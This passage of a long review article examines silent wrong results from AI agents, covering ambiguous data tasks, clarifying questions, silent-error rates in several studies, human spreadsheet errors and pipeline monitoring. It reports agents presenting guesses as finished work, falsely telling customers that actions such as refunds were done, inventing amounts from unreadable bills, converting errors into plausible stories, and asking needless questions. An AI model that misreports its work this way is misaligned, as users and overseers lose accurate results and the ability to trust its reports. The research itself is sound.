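| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 24% | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

Anyone who guesses between two equally plausible columns will be wrong about half the time, so these rates don't indicate poor modelling. The problem is that the agents presented their guesses as finished work. The paper's main result is that they flagged the ambiguity in none of the tasks.

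A closer audit in the same paper found, however, that Gemini 3 Flash noted the ambiguity in its working in 64 percent of runs, and GPT-5.4 did so in 30 percent. Depending on the model, 12 to 75 percent of final answers also stated which target the agent had chosen but did not invite a correction. Only GPT-5.4 invited one, in 4 percent of its answers. A user who reads "I predicted val_1" can object only if they know there was another possible target.

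In the bicycle task, Gemini 3 Flash predicted the sum of val_1 and val_2 instead of choosing one column. It assumed that the two columns were rentals by casual and registered riders, which the original table lists separately. The submission was valid, but it scored 0.692, compared with 0.937 on the clear version.

When the agents weren't told the scoring rule, they worked towards a wrong one in 5 to 18 percent of tasks. In another 8 to 49 percent, they submitted something trivial, such as the same prediction for every row. The researchers count both as silent failures. But telling the agents the rule hardly changed the share of trivial submissions for four of the five models, so the missing rule probably wasn't the main cause of those submissions.

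### One clarifying question

In the version that allowed a question, an agent could inspect the data and then either ask one question of fewer than 50 words or write "NONE". The answers recovered roughly 60 to 90 percent of the points lost to the ambiguous target, and most or all of the smaller loss from a missing scoring rule.

The helper was another AI model that had the correct answer, was always available and had been told to answer truthfully. A real shop owner may be busy, misunderstand the question or not have decided yet, but could also answer more than one question. The experiment shows that the agents could use the missing information once they had it, but not how much they would learn from a real person.

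The researchers also tried two prompts to see whether agents would ask only when necessary. The first simply allowed a question, and agents asked one in 94 to 100 percent of the tasks with an unclear target, but also in 51 to 100 percent of the clear versions. Most of the needless questions were about style, information already in the instructions or topics the helper wasn't allowed to discuss. The second prompt told agents to ask only if they couldn't solve the task from the instructions and data, and warned of a penalty for needless questions. The table shows how often agents asked under the second prompt.

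| Model | Target unclear | Target clear | Scoring unclear | Scoring clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96% | 2% | 16% | 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 51% | 8% | 0% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

Both Gemini models handled unclear targets almost perfectly, but no combination of model and prompt worked well for both unclear targets and missing scoring rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest, but it failed to ask about missing scoring rules in 30 percent of cases. The prompts changed how readily the agents asked questions but did not make them better at detecting what was missing.

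A missing scoring rule is harder to notice than two columns called val_1 and val_2, because nothing in the data looks odd and an agent can carry on with a common default. In the scoring tasks, each agent mentioned the missing rule in its working in fewer than 10 percent of runs. The missing definition of the shop owner's "margin" is similarly hard to notice, because an agent can calculate some version of it from any sales table.

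The researchers created these gaps on purpose, so the results don't show how often agents misread ordinary requests.

### The same wrong fix on every run

*Confident and Wrong* studies agents' repeated attempts at the same task. Four models each tried to repair 50 bugs in well-known Python projects, with five runs per bug. The projects' own tests determined whether a fix worked.

| Model | Runs that submitted a fix | Runs that fixed the bug | Tasks with five submitted fixes, all wrong |
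|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 |

Ranking the agents only by how often they delivered something would have put GPT-5 first and Gemini last, although Gemini fixed more bugs. Gemini more often ended without a fix, which at least leaves nobody relying on a bad one.

One bug in Astropy, an astronomy library, silently converted certain data when a user added it to a table. The correct fix was to remove the conversion, but Claude interpreted the task as keeping the conversion and warning users about it. All five of Claude's fixes failed. GPT-5 misread the task the same way, and all five of its fixes failed too.

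The study compared the wrong fixes in tasks where all five runs submitted a fix that failed. For GPT-5, two wrong fixes for the same bug shared 36 percent of their code elements on average, compared with 5 percent for fixes to different bugs. The study concludes that the agents settled on one misreading and repeated it.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because any two fixes to the same part of a program will share some names. A model might also understand a bug but lack the skill to fix it, and fail in a similar way each time. Still, seven tasks produced five wrong fixes from at least three of the four models, so a second model may well make the same mistake as the first.

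An agent may interpret the same request differently from one run to the next. In *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 50 business questions to an agent at a large online marketplace, three times each. With the stronger of two models, the agent changed its source tables or its interpretation between runs on 41 of the 50 questions. An owner who repeated such a request might notice that the numbers differed, so agreement between runs is more informative for some tasks than for others.

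### Repairing code that already works

In another test, *Confident and Wrong* gave agents the original bug report with code that had already been repaired, so the right response was to change nothing. Each of the four models had 50 runs across ten tasks. GPT-5 had the lowest error rate, editing the working code in 60 percent of its runs, and the highest rate was 90 percent. The study counted every edit as a mistake, even harmless ones.

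The agents accepted the premise of the request without acting on evidence against it. An owner could cause the same problem by asking an agent to remove duplicate customers from a list that an employee had already cleaned. The agent might then merge two people who share a name.

The study also tested two prompts meant to prevent misreadings. The first told agents to describe the bug and their plan before editing anything. Claude's success rate went from 65.2 to 64.8 percent and GPT-5's from 44.4 to 46.0 percent. The second told GPT-5 to first write a small test that failed because of the bug, and its success rate was 44.0 percent. The second prompt helped in three of the five projects and hurt in the other two, where the extra work may have taken effort away from harder repairs.

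When an agent misreads a request, writing down its interpretation doesn't correct the mistake, and a test based on that interpretation checks for the wrong thing. But nobody read the descriptions before the agents continued, so the result doesn't show whether a user who saw "I will keep the conversion and add a warning" would have stopped the agent in time.

These were all programming tasks in a single language, and newer models than these four now exist.

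### Answers that are already in the data

Somewhat newer models still have trouble with incomplete requests. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 real conversations between users and coding agents. In 56 percent, the first instruction left out something the job turned out to need. But an agent could have examined the project and worked out 52 percent of the useful requirements that users added later.

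In one of the paper's examples, payments in an online shop often time out, so the user tells a coding agent to write a module that retries them. The payment records show that the timed-out payments usually went through and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that follows the request literally will charge customers twice, which it could avoid without asking the user if it read the records first.

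The researchers built 64 tasks on this pattern. Each task had five requirements. The short instruction covered at most two, and the project contained evidence of the rest. With complete instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol met all five requirements in 64 percent of tasks. With the short instructions, it did so in 11 percent on its first attempt. Having the agent plan first didn't raise the success rate of any of the three models tested.

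Agents told to treat the request as evidence of what the user needed met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements than agents told to follow it literally. They still did much worse than they did with complete instructions.

Inspecting the data can also help an agent work out what to ask. Trinh and colleagues tested agents on database questions with missing details that only a simulated colleague could supply. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 percent of the missing details when it could inspect the database, but only 11 percent when it saw just the written request. In the shop, an agent that opens the sales sheet might see that refunds appear as negative amounts and so know how to handle them. But the sheet doesn't show whether the owner counts delivery charges as a cost, so the agent has to ask or assume.

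### When a question is worth the interruption

An agent that asks about every choice hands the work back to the person who delegated it. A question is worth asking if

chance of a wrong guess × cost of the wrong result > cost of the question.

Suppose the agent has a 20 percent chance of guessing wrong about delivery charges, and a wrong margin would lead to bad pricing decisions that cost $200. Guessing costs $40 on average, far more than a minute of the owner's time is worth. The agent may be just as unsure which font to use in the email, but a wrong guess about that costs almost nothing.

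Trinh and colleagues built this trade-off into their score. It combines the share of gaps that an agent's questions resolve (recall) with the share of its questions that are relevant (precision):

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that resolves four of five gaps in a request but asks 50 questions, only four of them relevant, has a recall of 80 percent and a precision of 8 percent, for a combined score of 14.5 percent. The four models tested scored between 22 and 58 percent on the database tasks. They solved 86 to 91 percent of these tasks when they had every detail from the start, but only 5 to 39 percent when they had to decide what to ask.

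The timing of clarification also affects whether an agent succeeds. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) removed information from tasks and supplied it at different points in the run. When the goal was unclear, agents that got the missing information a tenth of the way through succeeded in at least one of three attempts on 78 percent of tasks. That fell to 50 percent when the information came three tenths of the way through, and to 40 percent when it never came. Agents left to decide when to ask did so too late to benefit much. In 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked in 52, on average 43 percent of the way through, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

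The best time for an agent to ask about an unclear request for a weekly report is when it writes the script. The answer then applies to every later run, whereas a question during the run at seven on Monday morning could delay the report until the owner wakes up.

Whether an agent asks for clarification depends partly on the software around the model. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), the same model asked in 31.8 percent of runs in one coding program and 10.5 percent in another, perhaps because only the first gave it a tool for asking.

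An owner can also ask the agent to list what is unclear. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that most of the older models tested could recognise the majority of ambiguous questions when told to look for ambiguity. Without that instruction, the models usually answered directly, asking for clarification in at most about 5 percent of cases. When looking for ambiguity, however, they also labelled many clear questions ambiguous, so such a list would contain false alarms.

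### Stating an assumption instead

The agent can also choose a definition and state it in the report: "Margin for November 30 to December 6: 31 percent, after the cost of goods but before delivery charges." The owner gets the report on time and can reply if the definition is wrong. If the data allows, the agent can give the margin both before and after delivery charges.

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave three research agents vague versions of research questions and scored the answers against the original questions. The agents mostly answered without noticing the vagueness. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption instead of asking, and in three of four comparisons these answers lost more quality than those from agents that had noticed nothing.

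But stating the assumption may not have made the answers worse. The researchers suggest that agents noticed a gap mainly when the request was especially hard to interpret. The scores also covered only the first answer, so they didn't measure the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can correct it.

That benefit depends on the owner reading the sentence before acting on the number. It is also lost if the agent has already done something the owner can't undo, such as emailing customers a new price list. The agent should ask before taking an action like that, and it can make the question easy to answer by proposing a definition. *PublicAgent* (2025) describes an agent that, when asked about "adults" with "high blood pressure", suggests defining them as people aged 18 and older with a reading of at least 140/90, and waits for the user to confirm.

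An agent can ask about a choice or state it as an assumption only if it has noticed the choice. A fixed list like the metric contract avoids this problem because the agent has to fill in the period, the exclusions and the formula even when they seem clear.

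## How often automations return silent wrong results

Published rates of silent errors range from about 6 to 76 percent. The studies tested different tasks and models, and divided the number of silent errors by different totals. The choice of total alone can nearly double a rate.

### Three rates from one audit

Yan and colleagues audited the failures of DS-STAR, an agent that analyses data and repeatedly checks its own plans. Running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it attempted 1,054 tasks from three public tests and scored zero on 580 of them. It delivered no result in 84 runs. Of the 970 results it did deliver, 405 looked normal but were wrong, and the agent reported no failure.

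| Question | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent fails, how often is the failure a silent error? | 405 of 580 zero-scored runs | 69.8% |
| When a result arrives, how often is it silently wrong? | 405 of 970 delivered results | 41.8% |
| When someone assigns a task, how often does a silent error follow? | 405 of 1,054 tasks | 38.4% |

An owner reading Monday's email already has a result, so the relevant rate is one like the 41.8 percent. For someone deciding whether to hand over a task, the relevant figures are the 38.4 percent and the 8 percent of tasks that produced nothing.

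The 69.8 percent figure is a poor measure of reliability because it can rise when the agent improves. If a new version of DS-STAR turned all 84 non-deliveries into correct results and changed nothing else, silent errors would make up 405 of 496 failures, or 82 percent.

Silent errors and non-deliveries together affected 46.4 percent of DS-STAR's tasks, the lowest share among the six existing agents in the comparison. The highest was 83.0 percent. The audit probably missed some silent errors, because it covered only runs that scored zero. Some tasks give partial credit, so a result with a few wrong values could earn points and be left out of the audit.

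The researchers gave each silent error one main type: wrong scope or selection, wrong transformation, wrong calculation, wrong output, or invented data. Errors of scope or selection affected 17.6 percent of delivered results. In an example from *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026), an agent makes this type of error when it queries the right database but fails to exclude trial accounts. Wrong transformations, such as a faulty join, affected another 12.4 percent. Together these two types account for about seven in ten silent errors, so checking only the final arithmetic would miss most of them.

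### Scripts that check construction safety

In *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, Uddin (2026) studied a situation closer to the shop owner's, in which people who can't program ask an AI for a script. An AI model wrote 150 requests for tools that apply US workplace safety rules to scaffolds, trenches, guardrails and similar hazards, with 50 each in the style of a safety manager, a foreman and a construction worker. Three other models each answered all 150, producing 450 Python scripts.

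Of these scripts, 384 ran without an error, but Gemini 3.1 Pro judged that 174 of them applied the safety rules incorrectly.

| Model | Didn't run | Ran, correct | Ran, faulty | Silent failure rate among scripts that ran | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 48 | 66 | 36 | 35.3% | 26.1–45.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 82 | 58 | 41.4% | 33.2–50.1% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 8 | 62 | 80 | 56.3% | 47.8–64.6% |
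| All | 66 | 210 | 174 | 45.3% | 40.3–50.4% |

Claude and GPT-4o-Mini produced almost the same number of correct scripts, 66 and 62, but Claude's incorrect scripts often crashed, while GPT-4o-Mini's nearly always ran. A user who judged the models by how often their scripts ran without crashing would have preferred GPT-4o-Mini.

In one case, a foreman asked for a tool to tell whether scaffold planks would break under two men. The script assumed that each man weighed 180 pounds and that the planks could hold 500 pounds. It compared 360 with 500 and printed "The scaffold planks are safe for two people." But the rules require a scaffold to hold at least four times the intended load, so the planks would have to hold 1,440 pounds. Planks that can hold 500 pounds may carry only 125, which is less than the weight of one worker.

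Some of the 174 scripts printed a correct answer. One correctly reported that a guardrail was too weak, but only because it used a heavy worker's weight. It never checked the strength that the rules require, so it would have passed the same guardrail for a 51-kilogram worker. Counting such a script as faulty makes sense for a tool that people will reuse with other numbers, but it makes the rate slightly higher than the share of wrong answers.

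The intervals account for chance variation between requests but not for the judge's mistakes. Gemini had no copy of the regulations and relied on its training. Two software developers graded 90 of the scripts and largely agreed with Gemini, but neither was a safety specialist. The study also told the models to make up realistic values for missing information so that every script could run unattended. An assistant in an ordinary chat could have asked for the worker's weight instead. Uddin chose the three models because they resembled what people got from free chat assistants, and much stronger models have since replaced them.

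### Rates from other studies

Rates vary as much in studies of other kinds of work. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) found that an agent told a customer it had completed an action, such as a refund, when it hadn't in 616 of 9,876 customer-service runs. These made up 35.6 percent of the 1,730 failures and 6.2 percent of all runs. Advani's method couldn't classify the closing messages of another 361 failures, so the share of all runs could be as high as 9.9 percent.

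In a second test, with tasks such as managing email and payments, Advani found that older models reported success in 75.8 percent of 1,879 failed runs. The sample contained no successful runs, so this figure doesn't show how often a report of success was false.

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs on security-related programming tasks and confirmed 170 silent failures. In these tasks, a program can pass its tests and still lack a necessary protection.

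*MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) gives results for models from late 2026, including versions of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. More than 20 agents built financial spreadsheets from scratch. On tasks of medium or greater difficulty, the best agent got 59 percent of the workbooks right, and on the hardest 20 tasks it got 45 percent right. A workbook counts as wrong if any answer in it is wrong, and one task asks for 130 answers.

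The table compares these rates. It also includes GPT-5's result from *Confident and Wrong*.

| Source | Task | Model | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advani | Customer service | Eight models, including GPT-5.2 | All runs | 6.2% |
| *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* | Security-related programming | Seven agent systems | All runs | 16.5% |
| Poeltl and colleagues | Financial spreadsheets, medium or harder | Best of more than 20 agents | All workbooks | 41%, including some visible failures |
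| Yan and colleagues | Data analysis | DS-STAR with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Delivered results | 41.8% |
| Uddin | Construction-safety scripts | Three small models from 2024 and 2025 | Scripts that ran | 45.3% |
| *Confident and Wrong* | Repairing software | GPT-5 | Submitted fixes | 56% |
| Advani | Email, payments and other apps | Four older models | Failed runs with a status report | 75.8% |

The two most similar rates are even closer when both are calculated as a share of all tasks. Uddin's 174 faulty scripts are 38.7 percent of all 450 requests, and the figure for DS-STAR is 38.4 percent of tasks. The similarity is a coincidence, since the two studies' tasks and models have little in common.

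### Which errors remain in stronger models

Poeltl and colleagues also looked for the cause of every wrong workbook. Across all agents, 44 percent of the failures came from misreading the instructions and 28 percent from poor professional judgment. One agent, for example, paid employees their full monthly salary twice a month. Another 15 percent were technical failures that a user might notice, such as blank answer cells or formulas that showed an error. Most of the rest were mistakes in building a model from clear instructions.

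Misreading and poor judgment caused 85 percent of the failures among the 12 agents based on Claude and GPT models. Only 13 percent were technical failures or mistakes in building the spreadsheet model, compared with 47 percent for the weaker agents. Most of the stronger agents' wrong workbooks therefore looked finished, although an agent may have warned the user about some of them.

On one task, seven agents gave a company's share capital balance, 933.6 million, when the question asked for the cash flow in or out of share capital, which was 26.4 million. Both figures belong in the workbook, so the wrong one would not look out of place.

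Better models fail less often, but crashes and broken formulas seem to disappear sooner than misunderstandings, so a larger share of the remaining failures is silent. An owner who switches to a stronger model should expect fewer wrong reports, but also fewer visible errors that signal a problem.

### Why an ordinary report may differ

None of these rates is a good estimate of how often the shop's weekly margin will be wrong. Researchers choose tasks that are difficult for current models, because a test that every model passes can't distinguish between them. In *MBABench-2.0*, the best agents solved most of the easy tasks, and the longest task would take an experienced person an estimated 33 hours. Calculating a weekly margin from three sources is much simpler.

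Other tests, such as Ambig-DS and *SilentProbe*, deliberately create the conditions for an error. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* planted faults at a rate of 25 percent and found that about 24.6 percent of answers were wrong without a safeguard. That figure mostly reflects the rate of planted faults.

Silent wrong results could also be more common in real use than in tests. Poeltl and colleagues revised their instructions to remove ambiguities, but a shop owner typing one sentence doesn't do that. Researchers usually test each task once with fixed data, whereas the supplier's website may change at any time.

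A field study could measure how often automations return silent wrong results by having experts work out the right results for a random sample of automations that ordinary users rely on. Such data is scarce. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, comes closer than the tests do because it records one agent system in daily operation. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents, in which an error signal failed to reach a person in a usable form at least 28 times. In the worst cases, the model turned an error into a plausible story for the user. But without a count of runs, the 22 incidents don't give a rate, and the record can include only failures that somebody eventually noticed.

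### How often people make errors in spreadsheets

People produce silent errors too, and researchers have studied them in spreadsheets for decades. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) lists two measures, the share of spreadsheets that contain an error and the share of cells that do. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that people working alone in 14 laboratory studies made errors in 3.9 percent of cells. Auditors and other inspectors closely examined 85 real workbooks and found at least one error in 94 percent of them.

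Pryor (2008), in *Correctness is not enough*, gives the formula that connects the two measures. If each distinct formula has a probability p of being wrong, a workbook with n of them contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At an error rate of 3.9 percent per formula, a workbook with 25 formulas has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one error, and a workbook with 100 has a 98 percent chance. Pryor counts distinct formulas because copying a formula down a column usually copies any mistake in it.

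The share of faulty workbooks also depends on what counts as an error. Panko's earlier review, *Spreadsheet Errors* (2000), combined seven audits of 367 real spreadsheets and found errors in 24 percent, but 273 of the spreadsheets came from one audit that reported only errors large enough to require additional tax. The audits from 1997 onwards, which mostly used better methods, found errors in 91 percent of 54 spreadsheets. Many errors are minor. According to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), two experienced auditors independently estimated that about 5 percent of spreadsheets contain what one of them called "show stopper" errors. Pryor adds that audited spreadsheets may not be typical, since companies may select those they already suspect or use most.

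Most of the people who made the errors didn't know about them. In one experiment in Panko's 2000 review, the median participant estimated a 10 percent chance of having made an error, but 86 percent of participants had made one.

Checking removes only some errors. In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, Bishop and McDaid (2008) asked 13 professionals and 34 students to correct a spreadsheet with 42 planted errors. The professionals corrected 72 percent and the students 58 percent. If a professional's check removed 72 percent of the errors, the error rate per formula would fall from 3.9 to 1.1 percent. A workbook with 100 formulas would still have a 67 percent chance of containing at least one error.

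These figures don't show whether people or agents are more reliable, because the two did different tasks. A person building a 40-cell spreadsheet has different opportunities to make mistakes than an agent searching hundreds of files.

### People and agents on the same tasks

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared four agent set-ups with 48 qualified freelancers, hired for the study, on 16 office tasks. The agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 percent lower than the freelancers'. On tasks that both completed, the agents needed 88.3 percent less time.

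One task was to copy data from images of bills into a spreadsheet, which was trivial for people. An agent that couldn't read the images made up plausible amounts and delivered an Excel file without mentioning the problem. A person who couldn't read a bill would probably leave the cell empty or ask. The models were from 2025, and current ones read images far better.

Newer results are closer to human performance. On KramaBench, one of the three tests in the DS-STAR audit, human experts scored 0.768 out of 1 and DS-STAR scored 0.484. RADAR, the agent that Yan and colleagues built, scored 0.723 with the same model as DS-STAR and 0.738 with GPT-5.6 Luna. RADAR beat the experts on wildfire questions, but the experts did better on biomedical questions, answering all of them correctly.

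Agents have also done better than people on *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a test from the data company Databricks of questions about 89,000 pages of US Treasury bulletins. Agents from early 2026 averaged only 34.1 percent, but three human annotators generally did worse on a subset of 30 questions. This may be because searching a century of tables is slow, tiring work for a person.

Poeltl and colleagues decided against a human comparison because, they argue, the result would depend on how experienced the people were, how long they had and whether a colleague reviewed their work. The same applies to the shop, where an agent might make more mistakes than an accountant with a free afternoon but fewer than an owner who does the sums late on Sunday night.

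### How small error rates add up

The shop's report needs a low error rate at every stage. Suppose the script handles the catalogue, the sales sheet, the invoices, the join and the calculation correctly 97 percent of the time each. If errors at the five stages are independent, meaning that an error at one doesn't make an error at another more or less likely, the chance that all five are right is

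0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.86.

About one report in seven would then contain an error. For 99 percent of reports to be error-free, each stage would have to be right 99.8 percent of the time.

Whether errors at different stages are independent matters little in this calculation. If they never occurred in the same week, 85 percent of reports would be error-free, almost the same as with independent errors. If they always occurred together, the figure would be 97 percent.

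Repeating the run has a larger effect. With a 2 percent chance of an error each week, and again assuming independence, the chance of at least one wrong report in a year is

1 − 0.98⁵² = 0.65, or 65 percent.

An automation that produces a weekly report would need an error rate of about 0.2 percent per report to have a 90 percent chance of going a year without a wrong one.

This calculation depends on errors being independent from week to week, and often they aren't. A half-loaded page may affect one Monday and not the next, but a script that computes margin as a share of cost is wrong every week. If all errors were lasting, a 2 percent chance of an error would mean a 98 percent chance of 52 correct reports and a 2 percent chance of 52 wrong ones. The average would still be about one wrong report per year, as with independent errors. But carefully checking a single report would expose a lasting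 error, while revealing almost nothing about intermittent ones.

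## Checking the data while the automation runs

An error that affects only some Mondays calls for a check that runs every Monday. Software can do this by comparing the new data with data from earlier runs, or by checking each operation, such as a filter or a join, against what the data contains.

### Learning what a field looks like

Scrapers were breaking long before AI agents wrote them. *Wrapper Maintenance* (Lerman, Minton and Knoblock, 2003) describes a program that learns the usual form of a field from correct values and then tests new values against that form.

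The program first splits each value into tokens, which are words, numbers and punctuation marks. It assigns each token several types, from general to specific. For example, "Boulevard" is a string of letters, a capitalized word and the word "Boulevard". This lets the program find a common form in values that share no words, such as the paper's example addresses "512 Oak Street" and "4676 Admiralty Way".

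Next, the program looks for patterns that occur more often than chance would explain. Suppose it has already found that the addresses start with a number and a capitalized word, and is testing whether to add a second capitalized word. Capitalized words make up 18 percent of the types in the examples. If types came in random order, the chance of all five addresses continuing with a capitalized word would be 0.18⁵, or about 0.0002. This is below the chosen limit of 0.05, so the program keeps the longer pattern. It tests more specific patterns, such as those with the word "Street", in the same way.

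The program learns only from correct values, because nobody can list everything a broken scraper might return. It therefore keeps more detail than it would need to tell two known fields apart. The rule "starts with a number" is enough to distinguish street addresses from city names, but a program with only that rule would accept a zip code as an address.

Finally, the program tests new values. If r of N earlier values matched a pattern, about n × r / N of n new values should match it too. The program adds up the deviations from these expected numbers:

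q = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected.

The sum also includes simpler measures, such as the average number of tokens per value and the share of numbers. If q is larger than chance variation would plausibly produce, the program reports that the scraper has failed.

Suppose 90 percent of the supplier's prices used to begin with a dollar sign and a number, while the rest said "Call for price". After a redesign, the script copies product names instead. Of 100 new values, 90 should match the dollar-sign pattern but none do, so this pattern alone adds (0 − 90)² / 90 = 90 to q. That would put q above the limit in the paper's test, which would be about 24 with eight measures.

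The same check would probably miss the error in the promotion described earlier, where the script copies the crossed-out price, because that price has the same form as the new one.

### Ten months of testing

Lerman and colleagues monitored 27 scrapers from May 1999 to March 2000, on sites including Amazon and Yahoo's stock quotes. Every 7 to 10 days they repeated a set of 15 to 30 queries for each scraper and compared the results with the last correct ones. They then checked all 438 comparisons by hand and found 37 changes. The program had detected 35 of them and raised 13 false alarms:

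precision = 35 / (35 + 13) = 0.73

recall = 35 / 37 = 0.95.

The paper's abstract rounds the period to a year and reports 16 mistakes, but the precision figure matches the 13 false alarms and two missed changes reported in the main text.

About one alarm in four was false. Of the 401 comparisons in which nothing had changed, 3 percent raised a false alarm, which works out to one or two a year for a scraper that runs weekly. Seven of the 37 real changes weren't errors either, because they came from edits to the scrapers themselves, such as including the dollar sign in a price.

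Ten of the false alarms involved either web addresses containing session codes or long, irregular fields such as movie times. Another occurred because most stock prices had fallen on the day the program collected its examples and risen on the day of the test. More varied examples would prevent some of these alarms. But when a reference site changed "km2" to "sq km", the alarm was unavoidable because the program checks the form of a value.

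Without the patterns, simpler measures such as length and the share of digits found far fewer changes. On 278 of the comparisons, their precision was 0.92 but their recall was only 0.55.

Once a check has detected a change, software can try to repair the scraper. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) describes scripts that answer questions from live websites and an agent that repairs them when the sites change. About 5 percent of the scripts needed repair during the evaluation, and the agent got all of them running again. But a repair starts only if a script raises an exception, returns nothing or gives an obviously invalid answer, so a script that began returning a plausible but wrong price would not be repaired or counted in the 5 percent.

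### Limits learned from earlier runs

A table can also have the wrong number of rows, too many empty cells or an unusual mix of values, even if each value has the right form. *Auto-Validate by-History* (Tu, He and colleagues, 2023) presents a system for recurring data pipelines, which process a new batch of data every hour or day. The system measures these properties in past runs and sets limits for the next one. If a job has always produced 50 rows, one for each US state, a run with 10 rows is probably wrong.

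Most measures vary more than that, so the limits need some width. Suppose a measure has an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ, which describes how far it typically strays from the average. If the limits are μ − β and μ + β, then for data without errors,

chance of a false alarm ≤ (σ / β)².

In the shop example, suppose the script has collected an average of 240 prices per run, with a standard deviation of 2. Limits of 230 and 250 would cause false alarms in at most (2 / 10)² = 4 percent of runs. The run that ended after page 10 of the catalogue returned 200 prices, so it would trigger a warning. Widening the limits to 220 and 260 lowers the maximum false alarm rate to 1 percent, but a run that missed one page of 20 products would then pass, with exactly 220 prices.

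The formula holds for any distribution, so it usually overestimates the rate of false alarms. If the count follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve, limits of 230 and 250 produce fewer than one false alarm in a million runs. Tu and colleagues use this tighter estimate for row counts and some other measures.

Each additional limit adds to the risk of false alarms, so the system selects only some of them. It creates 60 damaged versions of each column, for example by multiplying the numbers by 10, 100 or 1,000, emptying some cells or removing half the rows. It then adds the limit that catches the most damaged versions not already caught, relative to its risk of a false alarm, and repeats this until the total risk reaches a ceiling. It typically selects two or three limits per column.

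Fixed limits don't suit data that grows, so the system sets limits for the daily increase instead of the total. If a website had 100,000 visits on the first day, 103,000 on the second and 105,000 on the third, the system checks the increases of 3,000 and 2,000. For data with a weekly pattern, it can compare each day with the same day a week earlier.

The researchers followed 2,000 columns from Microsoft's pipelines through 60 runs each. The system outperformed more than 20 other methods at catching altered data without raising false alarms. It also detected all three past incidents that Microsoft's engineers pointed out, including a daily file of 21 kilobytes instead of the usual 4. However, one of the two main tests used the same ten kinds of damage that had guided the choice of limits, which gave the system an advantage.

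In numeric columns, the hardest errors to detect were single digits that had been changed or deleted. Such an error may barely change the column's average, so a misread digit on one of the shop's invoices could also go undetected.

### Choosing when to warn

The data pipeline in *From Ad-Hoc Scripts to Orchestrated Pipelines* (2026) uses a simpler rule that reacts to a 90 percent drop in data volume. Under that rule, the shop's script could lose 215 of its 240 prices without a warning. According to the paper, the rule misses gradual declines and handles weekends and holidays poorly, and the team is developing learned limits to replace it.

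A stricter rule can raise too many false alarms. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes a rule at Meta that notified engineers when the share of filled-in values in a column fell by more than 30 percent. So many of the notifications were false alarms that the engineers silenced them and eventually abandoned the method. Some had obtained more precise warnings by adjusting the threshold by hand, but that took considerable effort.

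Meta's newer system, GATE, compares each day's data with data from several individual earlier days. A system that compared Monday only with Sunday, or with an average of the past week, could mistake an ordinary difference between weekdays and weekends for an error. GATE also groups columns that tend to change together and monitors each group. In a case study with Instagram data, its precision was on average 2.1 times that of an existing method. But GATE is designed to warn only about errors large enough to harm a machine-learning model, which can often tolerate a broken column, so it might not warn the shop about a broken price column that would damage its margin.

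Some patterns repeat too rarely for a small automation to learn. The shop's sales may double in the week of Black Friday, and a script that has run only since the spring has no earlier Black Friday to compare it with.

Frequent checks can take little computation, because some storage formats already save a table's row count, its number of empty cells, and the lowest and highest value in each column. *Zero-Scan Data Quality* (Verma, Rawat and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn uses these stored figures to monitor more than 200,000 tables without reading their rows. Its previous method, which read the data, covered about 3,000. LinkedIn could evaluate roughly 60 percent of the rules its staff had written for their data using the stored figures alone.

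At LinkedIn, an old job once marked every record in an important table as inactive and dropped about 3 percent of the rows, without an error message. The bad data reached 17 applications and reports to customers. Verma and colleagues believe that tracking when the table changed would have exposed the problem within minutes. That is uncertain, because wrong data can arrive on time, and a 3 percent loss may be within the normal range. The lowest and highest values in the status column would have been a clearer sign, since both would have been "inactive".

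### The first run

A new automation has no past runs to compare against, and its first few may be a poor standard for later ones. Tu and colleagues assume that past runs are free of errors because engineers usually check the first few by hand, but the shop owner may not have checked any. If the script has computed margin as a share of cost since the first Monday, a check against past runs will raise an alarm only when somebody corrects the formula.

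Collecting a history also takes time. The Microsoft system gave good results with seven days of data and the best results with 28. If a weekly report needs as many runs, collecting seven will take seven weeks, and collecting 28 will take more than six months.

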